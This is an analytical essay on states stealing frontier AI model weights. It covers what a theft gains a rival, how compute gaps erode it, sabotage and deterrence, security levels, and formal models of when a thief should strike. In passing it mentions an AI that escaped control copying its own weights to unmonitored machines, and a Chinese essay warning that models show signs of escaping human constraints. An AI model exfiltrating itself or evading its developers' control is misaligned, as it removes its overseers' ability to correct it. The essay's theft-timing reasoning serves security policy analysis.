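A state may also get algorithmic secrets separately from the weights. Toner notes that such a secret may be only a sentence or two long, and that researchers carry these secrets in their heads when they change employers. In 2023 an intruder got into OpenAI's internal messages and took information about how the company develops its technology. Banerjee thinks that anyone who can steal a model's weights has probably stolen many of the secrets too. A thief who has only the weights is therefore a simplified case, and perhaps an unlikely one.

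Even a thief with both would lack the leader's chips and later improvements. A copy of Claude Mythos Preview taken in April 2026, for example, would have lacked the gains in cyber skills that AISI found in a later version. The thief would have to make any improvements to its copy itself.

### Which models would be worth stealing

Most of the motives Banerjee lists are weak ones for a state. Selling public access to a stolen model would probably lose money, because a state such as Russia has too few chips to match OpenAI's prices and OpenAI could respond by releasing a better model. Another government might pay $100 million or more for the weights, but Banerjee doubts they would be worth much to the buyer. Activists might publish the weights on principle, but a state would have little reason to, since the developer could recognise its model and the theft would then become a diplomatic problem.

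A state might also want a model without safeguards, for mass surveillance or weapons development. A model that had escaped its developer's control might also copy its own weights to computers where nobody was watching it.

Banerjee thinks stolen weights are overrated, mainly because open models may soon be just as good. Open models are about four months behind on general tests, though further behind on some skills. A state that steals a model already on sale therefore gets something it could soon download for free.

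In the meantime, the state's developers can pay to use the model and train their own models on its answers. Toner stresses that this technique, called distillation, can speed up or replace some stages of training but cannot copy a model wholesale. It is cheap, however, and the think tank CNAS (2026) points out that it bypasses the security protecting the weights and saves the rival's scarce computing power, because American data centres generate the training material.

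Outsiders cannot distil a model that a company has not released. Banerjee concludes that the main prize is an unreleased model that speeds up AI research, such as a future GPT-8 that makes OpenAI's research five times as fast. Even if open models matched it after only four months, a thief who could use it equally well would by then have made 20 months of ordinary progress instead of four. The thief would keep those gains after everyone else had an equally good model.

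Banerjee suggests that a model with no such effect on research may not be worth stealing. That seems too strong for models with military uses. Mythos Preview was probably more than six months ahead of the best open models in cyber skills, and Anthropic did not put it on general sale. A state that stole a model like that could use it to look for flaws in an enemy's software, which would take far fewer chips than competing in AI research.

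### Two states with the same research model

Suppose that a state steals the model that its rival uses to automate AI research. Both now have equally good AI researchers, but the thief has fewer chips. Suppose also that the pace of progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, which is an assumption, not a finding:

$$\text{thief's pace} = \text{leader's pace} \times \sqrt{\frac{\text{thief's computing power}}{\text{leader's computing power}}}$$

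A thief with 10% of the leader's computing power then advances at about 32% of the leader's pace, and one with 20% advances at about 45%. If the thief can use the model immediately, the theft closes the gap completely, but it starts to reopen the next day.

The table shows how far behind the thief would be, in months of the leader's progress, and how long the thief would need, at its own pace, to reach the point where the leader already is.

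| Time since the theft | Gap with 10% of the chips | Time to cover it | Gap with 20% of the chips | Time to cover it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4.1 months | 13 months | 3.3 months | 7 months |
| 12 months | 8.2 months | 26 months | 6.6 months | 15 months |
| 24 months | 16.4 months | 52 months | 13.3 months | 30 months |

Two years after stealing the weights, a rival state with a tenth of the leader's chips would have a model as good as the one the leader had 16 months earlier. At its own rate of progress, the rival would need more than four years to match the leader's latest model.

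The theft still helps a great deal. If the model makes research five times as fast, as in Banerjee's example, the leader makes five years of ordinary progress in a year. The thief with 10% of the chips makes about 1.6 years of progress, compared with about four months without the stolen model. It also starts level with the leader instead of behind.

The square root is quite a favorable assumption for the thief. AI researchers and their experiments both run on chips, so a tenth of the chips allows about a tenth of the research effort. Taking the square root of that fraction corresponds to setting $\lambda$ at 0.5 in the equation that Chan and colleagues use for research progress. With $\lambda$ at 1, the thief would advance at 10% of the leader's pace, and with Ho and Whitfill's average of 1.40, at 4%. A low $\lambda$ makes sense if huge numbers of AI researchers mostly duplicate one another's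 work. The example also holds the leader's pace steady, although the leader would accelerate if r were above 1.

A state that stole the weights would probably have much more trouble finding the computing power to test research ideas than finding researchers. Chan and colleagues estimate that OpenAI's chips could do the work of about 20 million researchers, so a state with a tenth as many chips could still have the equivalent of two million. Stealing algorithmic secrets would reduce the computing power it needs, because a state that knows which of the leader's experiments succeeded does not need to repeat the failures. A state that kept stealing secrets after taking the weights could fall behind more slowly than the table suggests.

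### How far China is behind in computing power

In most of these arguments, the rival is China, but estimates of its computing power relative to America's differ enormously, partly because they measure different things.

The most detailed recent estimate covers one data centre in Inner Mongolia, run by Huawei, China's biggest designer of AI chips. In *What Huawei’s Horinger data center reveals about China’s compute gap*, Cottier and Bye (2026) used satellite images of the site's cooling equipment to work out how much power its buildings can supply, and Huawei's sales to work out which chips are inside. They estimate that it has as much computing power as 81,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips (90% range 36,000 to 141,000), or about 7% of the capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee and the largest in the world. Epoch AI's *Huawei Horinger* projects that the Huawei site will reach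 the equivalent of 141,000 H100s in early 2028.

Horinger and Colossus 2 are only part of each country's computing capacity. Two other Chinese data centres probably have as much capacity as Horinger or slightly more, so the three together have roughly a fifth of Colossus 2's capacity. Huawei had also sold 907,000 of its 910C chips by the end of March 2026, more than eight times as many as Cottier and Bye think are operating at Horinger. The United States has other large sites too.

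The gap in chip production looks even wider. In *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, Somala and Bye (2026) multiply the number of chips by the performance of each and find that Huawei will produce about 1/25 as much computing power as Nvidia. This again compares two companies rather than two countries. Nvidia sells worldwide, and China also has chips from other makers, including Nvidia.

China looks much stronger when measured by total data-centre power than by AI computing power. *The Chinese AI Infrastructure Boom* (Everlyn, Patel and Schaabi, 2026) counts 56 gigawatts of data-centre capacity in the United States at the end of 2026 and more than 24 in China. These totals cover every kind of data centre, and Huawei's chips do less work than Nvidia's with the same electricity.

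*Why America Wins*, from the AI Futures Project (the group behind *AI 2027*), addresses the question and puts America's computing power at five times China's. The table shows what each ratio would mean for a thief if progress scaled with the square root of computing power.

| Comparison | China's share of the American figure | Thief's pace |
|---|---|---|
| Chip production, Huawei and Nvidia | about 4% | 20% |
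| Large single sites, Horinger and Colossus 2 | about 7% | 26% |
| National computing power in *Why America Wins* | about 20% | 45% |
| Power capacity of all data centres | about 43% | 65% |

The AI Futures Project argues that progress depends on how much computing power a country concentrates in a single project, so none of these ratios is quite the right measure. It estimates that OpenAI had 5–10% of the world's advanced computing power and DeepSeek barely 1%, or 10–20% of OpenAI's share. China as a whole had about 15%, and putting half of that into one project would have roughly matched OpenAI. This is why the AI Futures Project thought that China might be only three to six months behind with a fifth of America's computing power.

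The shares have probably changed since, but a government could still pool existing chips much faster than its industry could make new ones. How fast a state could progress with stolen weights would therefore depend partly on politics. Pooling would take chips away from other companies and uses, and the United States could respond by pooling its own chips.

### Whether theft keeps a lead from becoming decisive

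Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum argue that if rivals can always copy the leader's model, perhaps no model can be decisive. They use a scale of five security levels, and at the highest, a company can withstand a top-priority operation by a state with ample resources. Observers generally place AI companies at level 2 or 3, and Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum think quick fixes are very unlikely to raise one to level 4 or 5 within a few months. Until a company reaches those levels, a capable state can steal its latest model and catch up.

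Toner was just as pessimistic in an interview with 80,000 Hours recorded in September 2025. Asked whether the United States was on track to stop China from taking its best models at the last minute, she answered "No." She thought the best hope was that China would see too little difference between open and closed models to bother stealing the closed ones. The difference may be that small for models on sale, but this would offer little protection to an unreleased model that had automated AI research.

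Her interviewer, Rob Wiblin, said that if China will probably have a copy soon after an American company trains the best model, the United States gains less from training it first. Its remaining advantage would be having more chips to run the model on. Toner agreed that likely theft should weaken the case for moving fast, especially when moving fast is risky. But she did not think it settled the question, because using the best model to build better ones also takes computing power, which the thief may not have.

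A rival state can keep the lead small through theft only if it can steal repeatedly. In the example above, a state that has a tenth of the leader's chips and steals one model is 16 months behind after two years. If it could steal a new model every six months, it would never be more than about four months behind. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that the state must be skilled enough to use and improve the model it steals.

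The state must also put the stolen model to use quickly. If AI research is running at ten times today's pace, a two-month delay between the theft and the model's first useful work would set the state back by 20 months of progress at today's pace. That may not matter if dominance requires a lead of fifteen capability levels, since regular thefts would keep the gap far smaller. But if a lead of one level is enough, the state has to get the crucial model running before the leader uses it.

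Better security could restore the lead. The same AI that automates research might find and fix weaknesses in its developer's systems. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum acknowledge this possibility and say it depends on whether AI helps attackers or defenders more. If it helps defenders more, theft could become impossible at about the time a copy would be most valuable, which is a danger for any state waiting to steal one.

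Transformer's *America's sloppiness could boost China's AI race* quotes Holden Karnofsky of Anthropic, who said that stopping states from stealing American weights would take "extreme" measures that seemed incompatible for now with developing AI at high speed.

Strict security may still be worth the delay. Suppose a leader is six months ahead and strict security would slow its research by 20% for a year. It would lose 2.4 months of progress, while a theft would eliminate the whole six-month lead. Counting only the lead, the security is worthwhile if it reduces the chance of theft by more than 40 percentage points. But each company bears the delay itself, and a company with a close American competitor might lose its lead long before any state stole from it.

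### Sabotage instead of theft

A rival that cannot keep up even with a stolen model could try to slow the leader down. Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed in 2025 that the threat of such interference could prevent a race altogether. They call this mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM), after the Cold War's mutual assured destruction. As Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum describe it, every state would expect its rivals to disable any attempt to build superintelligence, by covert sabotage or cyberattacks if possible and by bombing data centres as a last resort, so none would try. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang think such threats would cost a state much less than trying to win the race and be less likely to fail.

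Sabotage directly targets the leader's computing power, the one advantage a thief cannot copy, but it has to do a lot of damage just to keep the gap from growing. A thief with a tenth of the leader's chips advances at 32% of the leader's pace, so it would have to keep the leader's research halted about 68% of the time. With a fifth of the chips, it would have to do so 55% of the time.

Cyberattacks have rarely had such lasting effects. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum note that very damaging ones have been rare even in wars involving the states best at them. A missile strike on a data centre would do more damage, but it could start a war between nuclear powers.

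They also doubt that sabotage could stop AI progress for good, because researchers can keep improving algorithms and chips without a giant data centre. In time, those improvements would let a developer surpass today's best models using smaller, scattered sites, which are harder to find and destroy. Deterrence might therefore delay a decisive model by some years without preventing it.

A threat of sabotage also works only if every government takes it seriously and can tell what the others are doing. A state that hid its most advanced project could lead a rival to bomb the wrong data centre. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum still do not reject deterrence, because the delay it causes would give people more time to make AI safe, and because an unrestrained race could also end in nuclear war. They cannot say whether deterrence or an unrestrained race is more likely to lead to nuclear war.

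A state that relies on stealing models has a reason not to attack the leader's laboratories, since an attack would delay the next model worth taking and probably lead to tighter security. If the leader makes theft impossible, the rival loses that reason. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum point out that if the leader's defences also defeat cyberattacks and covert sabotage, deterrence would rest entirely on the threat of missiles. Very good security could therefore make a confrontation more dangerous.

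### Whether better security encourages racing

When weights are easy to steal, the loser of a race soon has the best model too. Securing the weights makes winning more valuable and losing worse, so both sides have more reason to race.

Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum use a simple set of payoffs to describe how supporters of racing see the choice between two states. If neither races, each gets 3. If only one races, it gets 4 and the other gets 0. If both race, each gets 2. Only the order of the numbers is meant to matter, but they can show how theft might change the decision. Suppose that when one state races alone, the other steals its model with probability $p$, and that a successful theft leaves each with 2, as if both had raced. Racing alone is then worth

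$$4(1-p) + 2p = 4 - 2p$$

Racing alone is worth more than the 3 that each state gets from mutual restraint only if $p$ is below 50%. If theft is 70% likely, racing alone is worth 2.6, so a state that trusts its rival to hold back does better to hold back as well. If better security cuts the chance to 30%, racing alone is worth 3.4, so the state does better to race even if its rival holds back. The state left behind can then expect only 0.6 instead of 1.4. In either case, a state that is sure its rival will race should race too, so easy theft makes restraint stable only between states that trust each other.

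The example leaves out several good reasons for security. In the 80,000 Hours interview, Toner warned that if companies give up on protecting their models because they assume China will get them anyway, North Korea or a terrorist group might get them too.

A leader with secure weights can also slow down at less risk to its lead. If it stops for six months to make its next model safer, a rival with a stolen copy and a tenth of its chips gains about two months of the leader's usual progress, while a rival without the copy gains less. Security is therefore valuable even to someone who wants to avoid a race, provided the leader would use its lead to slow down. Karnofsky's remark gives reason to doubt that it would, since Anthropic was unwilling to slow down even for the sake of security.

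## When a thief gains by waiting

How soon a company needs strict security depends partly on when a thief would choose to steal. A state that steals a model's weights may be unable to steal again, so a state that could steal today might wait for a better model, even though it could lose its access in the meantime.

### One chance to steal

A simple model with invented numbers shows the trade-off. Stealing today's best AI model is worth $v$. A decisive model may appear later, and stealing that one would be worth $V$. It arrives at a rate of $a$ per year, so if $a$ is 0.5, the average wait is two years. The thief loses its access at a rate of $h$ per year as the company improves its security. The discount rate $d$ measures how much less a theft is worth for each year of delay. For now, suppose that any theft ends the thief's access for good.

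A thief who waits gets the decisive model only if it arrives before the access disappears. After discounting, waiting is worth

$$V \times \frac{a}{a+h+d}$$

Stealing now is worth $v$, so waiting pays only if

$$\frac{V}{v} > 1 + \frac{h+d}{a}$$

If $a$ is 0.5, $h$ is 0.5 and $d$ is 0.1, the decisive model has to be worth more than 2.2 times as much as today's for a thief to gain by waiting. If security improves faster and $h$ is 2, access lasts only six months on average and the threshold rises to 5.2. Without the risk of losing access, the threshold would be just 1.2, so that risk is the main reason not to wait.

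A thief that gets some warning has more reason to wait. Suppose that half the time it learns that its access is about to end and can still take whatever model the company has then. In the example, the threshold falls from 2.2 to 1.7 when $h$ is 0.5, and from 5.2 to 3.2 when $h$ is 2.

Banerjee gives the example of an unreleased model that makes research five times as fast. If open models are four months behind, stealing an ordinary model gains the thief four months. Stealing the research model gains a thief with as many chips as the developer those four months plus another 16 from faster research, so $V/v$ is 5. If the thief has a tenth of the chips, and progress is proportional to the square root of computing power, the total gain is only about nine months and $V/v$ is 2.3. The thief with more chips should wait if $h$ is 0.5 but not if it is 2. For the thief with fewer chips, waiting is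 barely worthwhile even if $h$ is 0.5.

Counting the months a theft gains leaves out whatever would make a model decisive. A government that thought one model would permanently settle its rivalry with another state might value it hundreds of times as much as an ordinary one, and would then wait for it even if it expected to lose its access within months. The ratio can also be high because $v$ is low. If open models were two months behind instead of four, an ordinary theft would gain half as much, and a thief would have less reason to risk its access on one. Good open models therefore discourage theft today but may encourage thieves to save their access for later.

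### Missing the moment, and stealing twice

The thief also has to recognise the decisive model in time. If it does so with probability $q$ and otherwise gets nothing, waiting is worth only $q$ times as much, so the threshold is divided by $q$. A thief with an even chance of recognising the model needs a ratio of 4.4 instead of 2.2. If the thief instead takes an ordinary model by mistake, it still gets $v$, and the threshold is only 3.4.

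Outsiders may not see how much of its research a company has automated, so Chan and colleagues want governments to consider requiring regular reports on it. These reports would help governments prepare, but any that were published or leaked would also help a thief decide when to steal. Companies could give the most revealing figures only to governments and auditors, who would have to keep those figures secure.

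The analysis so far assumes that the thief has only one chance. Banerjee raises this possibility in a footnote, because a company would probably tighten its security after a theft, but "wouldn't be surprised" if attackers had many chances, since security is hard. Suppose that an early theft ends the thief's access only with probability $b$. The thief can then steal today's model and still have a $1-b$ chance of keeping its access for the decisive one. Stealing early risks only $b$ times the value of waiting, so stealing now and trying again later is better than waiting unless $V/v$ exceeds the original threshold divided by $b$.

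The table shows how large $V/v$ must be before the thief should leave today's model alone.

| Assumptions | Access lasts two years on average ($h = 0.5$) | Access lasts six months on average ($h = 2$) |
|---|---|---|
| One theft only, and the thief always recognises the decisive model | 2.2 | 5.2 |
| The thief recognises it half the time ($q = 0.5$) | 4.4 | 10.4 |
| An early theft ends access one time in five ($b = 0.2$) | 11 | 26 |
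| Both | 22 | 52 |

Of the factors in the table, the most important is whether a theft ends the thief's access. A state that can usually steal a model without losing access has little reason to wait, even if a later model would be worth ten times as much.

An early theft might also make the next one harder without ruling it out. If it raised $h$ from 0.5 to 2, the thief should steal now and try again later unless $V/v$ were above 3.8. That is well below 11, so a company that can't keep a thief out completely might still discourage an early theft. But tightening security after a theft also gives the thief a reason to save its access for a more valuable model. A company that reliably detects thefts and responds this way should therefore expect fewer thefts, aimed at better models.

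A company can also push a thief to act too early. Suppose that $V/v$ is 4 and any theft ends access. With $h$ at 0.5, the thief waits and expects to gain 1.8 times $v$. If the company convinces the thief that security will soon be much better, so that $h$ is 2, the thief takes today's model and gains only $v$. If the company's loss equals the thief's gain, the company is better off losing an ordinary model now than risking the decisive one later. But a thief that kept its access could come back, and promising better security would be dangerous if the company then failed to deliver it.

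### Axelrod and Iliev on when to use a cyber capability

A state that has found a way into a rival's computer systems faces a similar choice. Axelrod and Iliev (2014), in *Timing of cyber conflict*, ask when the state should use it, given that using it may reveal it. They describe it by its Persistence, the chance that it will still work next year if left unused, and its Stealth, the chance that it will still work next year if used now.

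Each year brings a situation in which a certain amount is at stake. The state knows what is at stake now and how often larger and smaller stakes come up, but not when. It therefore sets a minimum and acts whenever the stakes reach it. Let $p$ be the chance that they do so in a given year, $G$ the average gain when they do, $w$ the value today of a dollar next year, $P$ the Persistence and $S$ the Stealth. The capability is then worth

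$$U = \frac{pG}{1 - wP + pw(P-S)}$$

In their main example, a die roll sets each year's stakes from 1 to 6, and $w$ is 0.9. With Persistence at 80% and Stealth at 40%, a state that acts only on a 6 gets a value of 2.94, because it has only an even chance of seeing a 6 before it loses the capability. Acting every year gives 5.47. The best policy is to act on a 3 or higher, which gives 5.77. If Persistence is 10%, the state should act whatever the stakes, and if Persistence is 100% and Stealth is 50%, it should wait for a 4 or higher.

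Greater Persistence makes waiting safer, and greater Stealth makes it less necessary. Waiting is also more attractive if a few events matter far more than the rest. Suppose the six possible stakes are 1, 2, 4, 8, 16 and 32, with Persistence at 80% and Stealth at 10%. By Axelrod and Iliev's formula, the state should wait for one of the top two. If the stakes instead run from 1 to 6, with everything else the same, it should act on any of the top four. They conclude that if the stakes are always the same, the state should use the capability as soon and for as long as possible.

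Persistence corresponds to $h$ in the model of theft. An $h$ of 0.5 means about a 61% chance of keeping access for a year, and an $h$ of 2 means about 14%. Stealth corresponds to $b$, since low Stealth means one use will probably end the state's access. In both models, a state should be patient if its access is durable, a theft would probably end it, and a rare prize is worth far more than the usual ones.

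Axelrod and Iliev's example of bad timing is China's halt to rare earth exports in September 2010, during a dispute over a Chinese trawler captain held by Japan. Electronics makers depend on these metals, and China controlled 97% of the world's exports. Japan released the captain within three days, but Japan, the United States and others then invested in production elsewhere so that China could not do this again. China could probably have kept this power for years if it had not used it, and Axelrod and Iliev think it should have saved it for something more important. A state that set off a security crackdown by stealing an ordinary model would be making the same mistake.

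Axelrod and Iliev think it made sense to use Stuxnet, a computer worm that damaged about a thousand centrifuges at an Iranian nuclear plant, promptly rather than wait. The worm depended on four unknown software flaws, any of which someone might have found and fixed, so it had low Persistence. Its designers also hid it well enough to avoid detection for 17 months, and the stakes were high. Everyday Chinese spying on American companies is harder to explain, because the stakes are usually moderate and the targets often notice. Axelrod and Iliev suggest that China may have expected its methods to stop working soon anyway, or expected careless targets not to notice them for years.

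Secret software flaws may not stay usable for as long as they did when "Timing of Cyber Conflict" was published. The paper cites evidence that researchers independently rediscovered only 3–5% of the known flaws in two popular browsers over three years, so a secret flaw could stay useful for a long time. It also predicts that if more people search for flaws, each flaw will be useful for less time and its owner will use it sooner. AI models such as Claude Mythos Preview now do much of that searching, which should make thieves less patient, unless the same models help them find new flaws as fast as the old ones are fixed.

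The comparison fails in two ways. Axelrod and Iliev assume that a state knows the current stakes, but a thief may not know how good a company's unreleased model is. They also treat each year's stakes as independent of the previous year's, but AI models tend to keep improving. A thief that passes up a good model can therefore usually expect a better one later, if the thief still has access.

### If progress is steady

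If no model is decisive and the leader's lead stays constant, waiting gains the thief nothing. A state six months behind can close the same six-month gap by stealing today or in two years, so $V/v$ is 1, and the threshold is always above 1. The thief should steal now, and again once the gap reopens, if it can. If each theft has a one-in-five chance of ending its access, and nothing else ends it, the thief can expect five thefts.

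A thief can gain by waiting if the lead is growing, even if no model is decisive. A thief with only one chance should wait as long as the value of the theft is growing faster than $h + d$, the combined rate at which delay erodes it. Suppose a state is six months behind and falls another 8.2 months behind each year, as a thief with a tenth of the leader's chips would under the square-root assumption. With $h$ at 0.5 and $d$ at 0.1, the state should wait about 11 months, until the gap is nearly 14 months. With $h$ at 2, it should steal at once.

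The real gap does not seem to be growing that fast. Epoch AI estimates that open models have fallen only about a month further behind closed ones since October 2025. Even if the gap grew from its current four months to six over the next year, the value of a theft would rise only 50%. That is less than the 60% a year at which delay erodes the value in the milder example, so the thief would still do better to act now.

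Waiting could even make a theft less valuable. *Inference Scaling Reshapes AI Governance* (2025) considers a future in which companies stop using more computing power to train their models and instead use a hundred times as much to run them. Stealing the weights would then save only the cost of training a model of about GPT-4's size. That cost has been falling about fourfold a year, so a thief who waited a year would save only a quarter as much. The thief would also still have to pay to run the model, which could cost much more than training it did.

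This is a useful warning against assuming that later weights must be more valuable, but it measures their value by the money a thief saves. A state that wants a lead in cyber operations cares more about what the model can do. Companies have also kept training larger models, so the scenario in the warning has not happened yet.

If progress is steady, a month of good security is about as valuable this year as next. Each theft shrinks the leading company's lead, but no single theft decides the contest. The company can therefore improve its security gradually and weigh each measure against the research time it takes up. Detecting thefts is valuable mainly because it limits how many times the thief can come back.

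### If one model is decisive

A decisive model can justify a long wait, but the thief then has to act at the right time. If automating AI research starts a software intelligence explosion, the thief may have very little time to act. Chan and colleagues calculate that AI progress could become ten times faster within about a year and a half of full automation, if $r$ (the returns to research effort) stays as high as the estimates they take from Ho and Whitfill. At that speed, a three-month delay sets the thief back by about two and a half years of progress at today's pace.

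A thief loses less by waiting to steal a model than by being slow to use one it has stolen, until the leader's advantage becomes decisive or the thief's access ends. If the thief takes three months to get the stolen model running, the leader improves its own copy throughout, and the thief starts two and a half years behind. If the thief instead waits three months before stealing, it gets the newer version and loses nothing in quality, but the leader has three more months to use its advantage or make theft impossible.

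A thief that waits for clear proof of an explosion will probably get it late. In Chan and colleagues' worked example, where $r$ is about 1.4, progress takes about twelve and a half months to become three times as fast, then less than five more months to become over ten times as fast. The thief could mistake the small speedup of the first few months for luck. A threefold speedup would be hard to miss, but it would leave the thief little time to act.

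Speed also lowers $q$. Suppose that a thief needs three months on average to recognise the decisive model and steal it. If the theft would remain useful for a year on average, the thief succeeds about 80% of the time and the milder threshold of 2.2 rises to about 2.8. If it would remain useful for only three months, the thief succeeds half the time and the threshold is 4.4. If it would remain useful for only one month, the threshold is 8.8. (These figures leave out the chance of losing access during the attempt.)

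Rapid progress also gives the thief a reason to wait, because it brings the decisive model closer. With $h$ at 0.5, raising $a$ from 0.5 to 2 lowers the threshold from 2.2 to 1.3. But faster progress makes the thief less likely to catch the model in time. Which effect is stronger depends on how much of the thief's work AI can speed up. Better AI might help an intelligence agency understand what it has learned, but recruiting sources and setting up data centres would still take months.

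A company's defences take time to build too, which is the main reason a decisive model is so dangerous for defenders. At the assumed arrival rate of 0.5 per year, if a company starts a one-year security programme today, there is a 39% chance that a decisive model arrives before the programme is finished. If the company starts a year from now, the chance is 63%. If it waits until the model appears, it will spend a year with a decisive model that it cannot protect.

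### How *AI 2027* times its theft

In *AI 2027*, China's leaders wait about eight months to steal a better AI model, which is the right choice under the simple model. Stealing Agent-1 in mid-2026 would raise China's research speed by nearly 50%. Agent-2, which they steal in February 2027, triples research speed at OpenBrain, an increase of 200%, so by that measure it is worth four times as much. For an expected wait of eight months, $a$ is 1.5, and the threshold is 1.4 if $h$ is 0.5 and 2.4 if $h$ is 2. Four exceeds both thresholds, so a thief with one chance should wait in either case.

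Waiting was the wrong decision if China could have stolen both models. With $h$ at 0.5, stealing Agent-1 first would have been better if that theft had less than a 35% chance of ending China's access. With $h$ at 2, the threshold rises to 60%. The Chinese agencies in the scenario think they may be able to steal only once, which makes $b$ close to 1 and justifies waiting. The case for waiting depends on that judgement, which the agencies could not test without risking the access they wanted to keep.

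By the same reasoning, China might have waited even longer. By June 2027 OpenBrain's research is running ten times as fast, an increase of 900%, so a theft then would have been worth four and a half times as much as the theft of Agent-2. Stealing in February was right only if China's leaders expected to keep their access for about five weeks or less. They had reason to worry, since the American government had just added security requirements to its contract with OpenBrain. But if a model improves this fast, a thief always has a reason to wait a little longer unless it fears losing access.

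After the theft, military and intelligence staff join OpenBrain's security team, and their first job is to prevent another one. In August, some Chinese officials suggest trying to steal the weights again, but China does not. The scenario's writers later called this a toss-up and agreed that China might very plausibly have stolen Agent-3 or Agent-4 as well. Their two main reasons for stopping at one theft were that OpenBrain and the government could quickly make another theft harder and slower to prepare, and that China had less to gain because it was only two or three months behind.

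The security reason is the stronger one. China has less to gain from a second theft only if a month of lead is worth the same as before, and in the scenario it is worth far more. By August, AI speeds up research about 25-fold in America and tenfold in China. At the American rate, two months produce 50 months of ordinary algorithmic progress. The true figure is lower because the pace was slower earlier in the summer, but even June's tenfold rate would produce 20 months of progress in two. A second theft could therefore have gained China years of progress, even though it was only weeks behind.

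But the explosion leaves time for only a few thefts. One reader who commented on the scenario before publication guessed that China would have stolen from OpenBrain again, but noted that OpenBrain builds only three main models before its security becomes very good in December 2027. If each theft takes months to prepare, a thief may have time for only two before then.

### How long strong security takes

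*Security Forecast* (Dean, 2025) explains the timetable behind the scenario. Dean uses RAND's five security levels but rates protection of weights and algorithmic secrets separately. At level 3, a company can protect its weights from criminal gangs and disloyal employees, and at level 5, from the most capable states. Dean expects leading American companies to reach level 3 for weights in 2026. In the scenario, the American government finds out about the theft of Agent-2 within a month, and OpenBrain moves to level 4. The step from level 3 to level 5 takes about a year, even with a top-priority government effort and superhuman AI working on cybersecurity.

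The forecast depends on a theft to trigger the strongest defences. A thief can therefore gain by waiting until a model worth taking appears, because the company may not start the year-long effort to build those defences until after the theft. In polls Dean took at AI security workshops, security professionals strongly agreed that a state would steal a leading American model before 2030. They also mostly thought that level 5 would need government help and more than six months of work. Polls at such workshops probably overrepresent people who already worry about theft, though these people also know the most about preventing it.

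A company needs to keep its security strong for as long as its model is worth stealing, because a state that fails to steal it once may try again. Dean defines protection at each level as a 95% chance of defeating an attempt to steal the weights within two months. If a state could make six such attempts a year, each with an independent 5% chance of success, it would have about a 26% chance of succeeding at least once that year. The true risk may be lower, since failed attempts would probably alert the company.

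Before *AI 2027* appeared, Leopold Aschenbrenner wrote in *Situational Awareness* that stealing GPT-4 would not do much for China without the methods used to train it. He worried most that a rival would steal an automated AI researcher "on the cusp of an intelligence explosion". The rival could then start an explosion of its own, even if it had been far behind, and "any lead the US had would vanish". In the terms of the simple model, Aschenbrenner thinks $v$ is small and $V$ enormous, which makes waiting the obvious choice for a thief with one chance.

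A thief with far fewer chips would soon fall behind again. Aschenbrenner answers that China might be able to build data centres faster than the United States, and might take fewer precautions. Huawei's chip production so far gives little support to the claim about data centres. But a rival that could immediately use the model for a decisive purpose would not need to stay level for long, and even a temporary tie would put pressure on the leader to cut corners on safety. Aschenbrenner thinks a lead of one or two years, but not one or two months, would leave time to make superintelligence safe.

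Aschenbrenner concludes that companies should start securing their weights years before they have a model worth stealing, because strong security needs new hardware, redesigned data centres and repeated testing. RAND also urged an early start, calling in 2024 for investment "starting today" in case AI improved rapidly over the next few years. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* says that securing hardware supply chains and facilities would probably take years. Dean's shorter estimate of one year assumes that the government treats the work as a top priority and that AI does much of it.

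A company that puts off improving its security may face a choice when it is close to a decisive model. It can carry on and risk a rival stealing the model, or stop until its security is ready and risk losing its lead. Aschenbrenner argues that starting early would also slow research less overall, since the government would eventually insist on a security crackdown, and imposing one all at once would be far more disruptive. That seems right if a decisive model is coming. If progress stays steady, some of the early spending would prove unnecessary, though the company would still have had fewer ordinary models stolen.

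Algorithmic secrets need protection even sooner. A thief can take them a little at a time, and in *AI 2027* Chinese spies do so for years because each small theft is easier and less noticeable than stealing the weights. In the simple model, $b$ is close to zero for secrets, so a thief has almost no reason to wait. Aschenbrenner thinks companies need to protect secrets from states years before they need to protect weights, because companies are already discovering the methods that later models will use. But Dean expects OpenBrain to secure its weights first, by the end of 2027, and its secrets only in 2028, because secrets are much harder to protect.

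The absence of known thefts doesn't show that a company's model weights are safe. *International AI Safety Report 2026* found no confirmed, publicly documented theft of model weights as of December 2025. That could mean that nobody was able to steal them, that nobody thought them worth stealing, or that someone with access was waiting to use it. Axelrod and Iliev warn defenders not to judge their vulnerability by what happens when the stakes are low, since an attacker may be waiting for higher stakes.

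## What rival states appear to believe and do

A state would time a theft by what it believes about AI, even if it is wrong. A government that expects steady progress has little reason to delay, while one that expects a single model to settle its rivalry with another state might wait for years. Governments don't publish such plans, so outsiders must infer them from what officials and companies say and do. Nearly all the public evidence concerns China.

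### What Chinese officials and developers say about superintelligence

In November 2026, Qiushi, the Chinese Communist Party's theory journal, published Qing Yuan's *How to Respond to the Practical Challenges of Global AI Governance*. Qing Yuan warned that the most advanced models already show signs of escaping human constraints, and that in an "intelligence explosion" AI might develop unexpected goals and could even threaten human survival. Qiushi's website repeated the passage eleven days later in *What Practical Challenges Does Global AI Governance Face?* (2026), so the editors evidently stood by it. According to Jacques Thibodeau's *Trump on superintelligence* (2026), Matt Sheehan of the Carnegie Endowment, an American think tank, called the passage the strongest language on existential risk in such an authoritative outlet.

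The warning is one sentence, after others about faked recordings of politicians, attacks on water and power systems, and autonomous weapons. The rest of the essay is mostly about international cooperation. Qing Yuan wants AI to stay under human control but does not call for slower development, and never suggests that the first country to set off an intelligence explosion would dominate the others. Thibodeau adds that the Chinese phrase can also mean, more loosely, a "burst" of intelligence, and that some readers may take the essay as the journal's own view rather than a change of policy.

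Someone can believe in an intelligence explosion without believing that it would make the AI's owner powerful. Qing Yuan describes such an explosion as a danger that no country could contain alone. A government that took this seriously would have reason to fear its rival's most advanced model, but also to hesitate before running a stolen copy.

Two months before the essay appeared, The Straits Times' *How China is preparing for the risk of AI escaping human control* (2026) reported that Chinese policymakers had been preparing for some of the risks that Anthropic's researchers describe.

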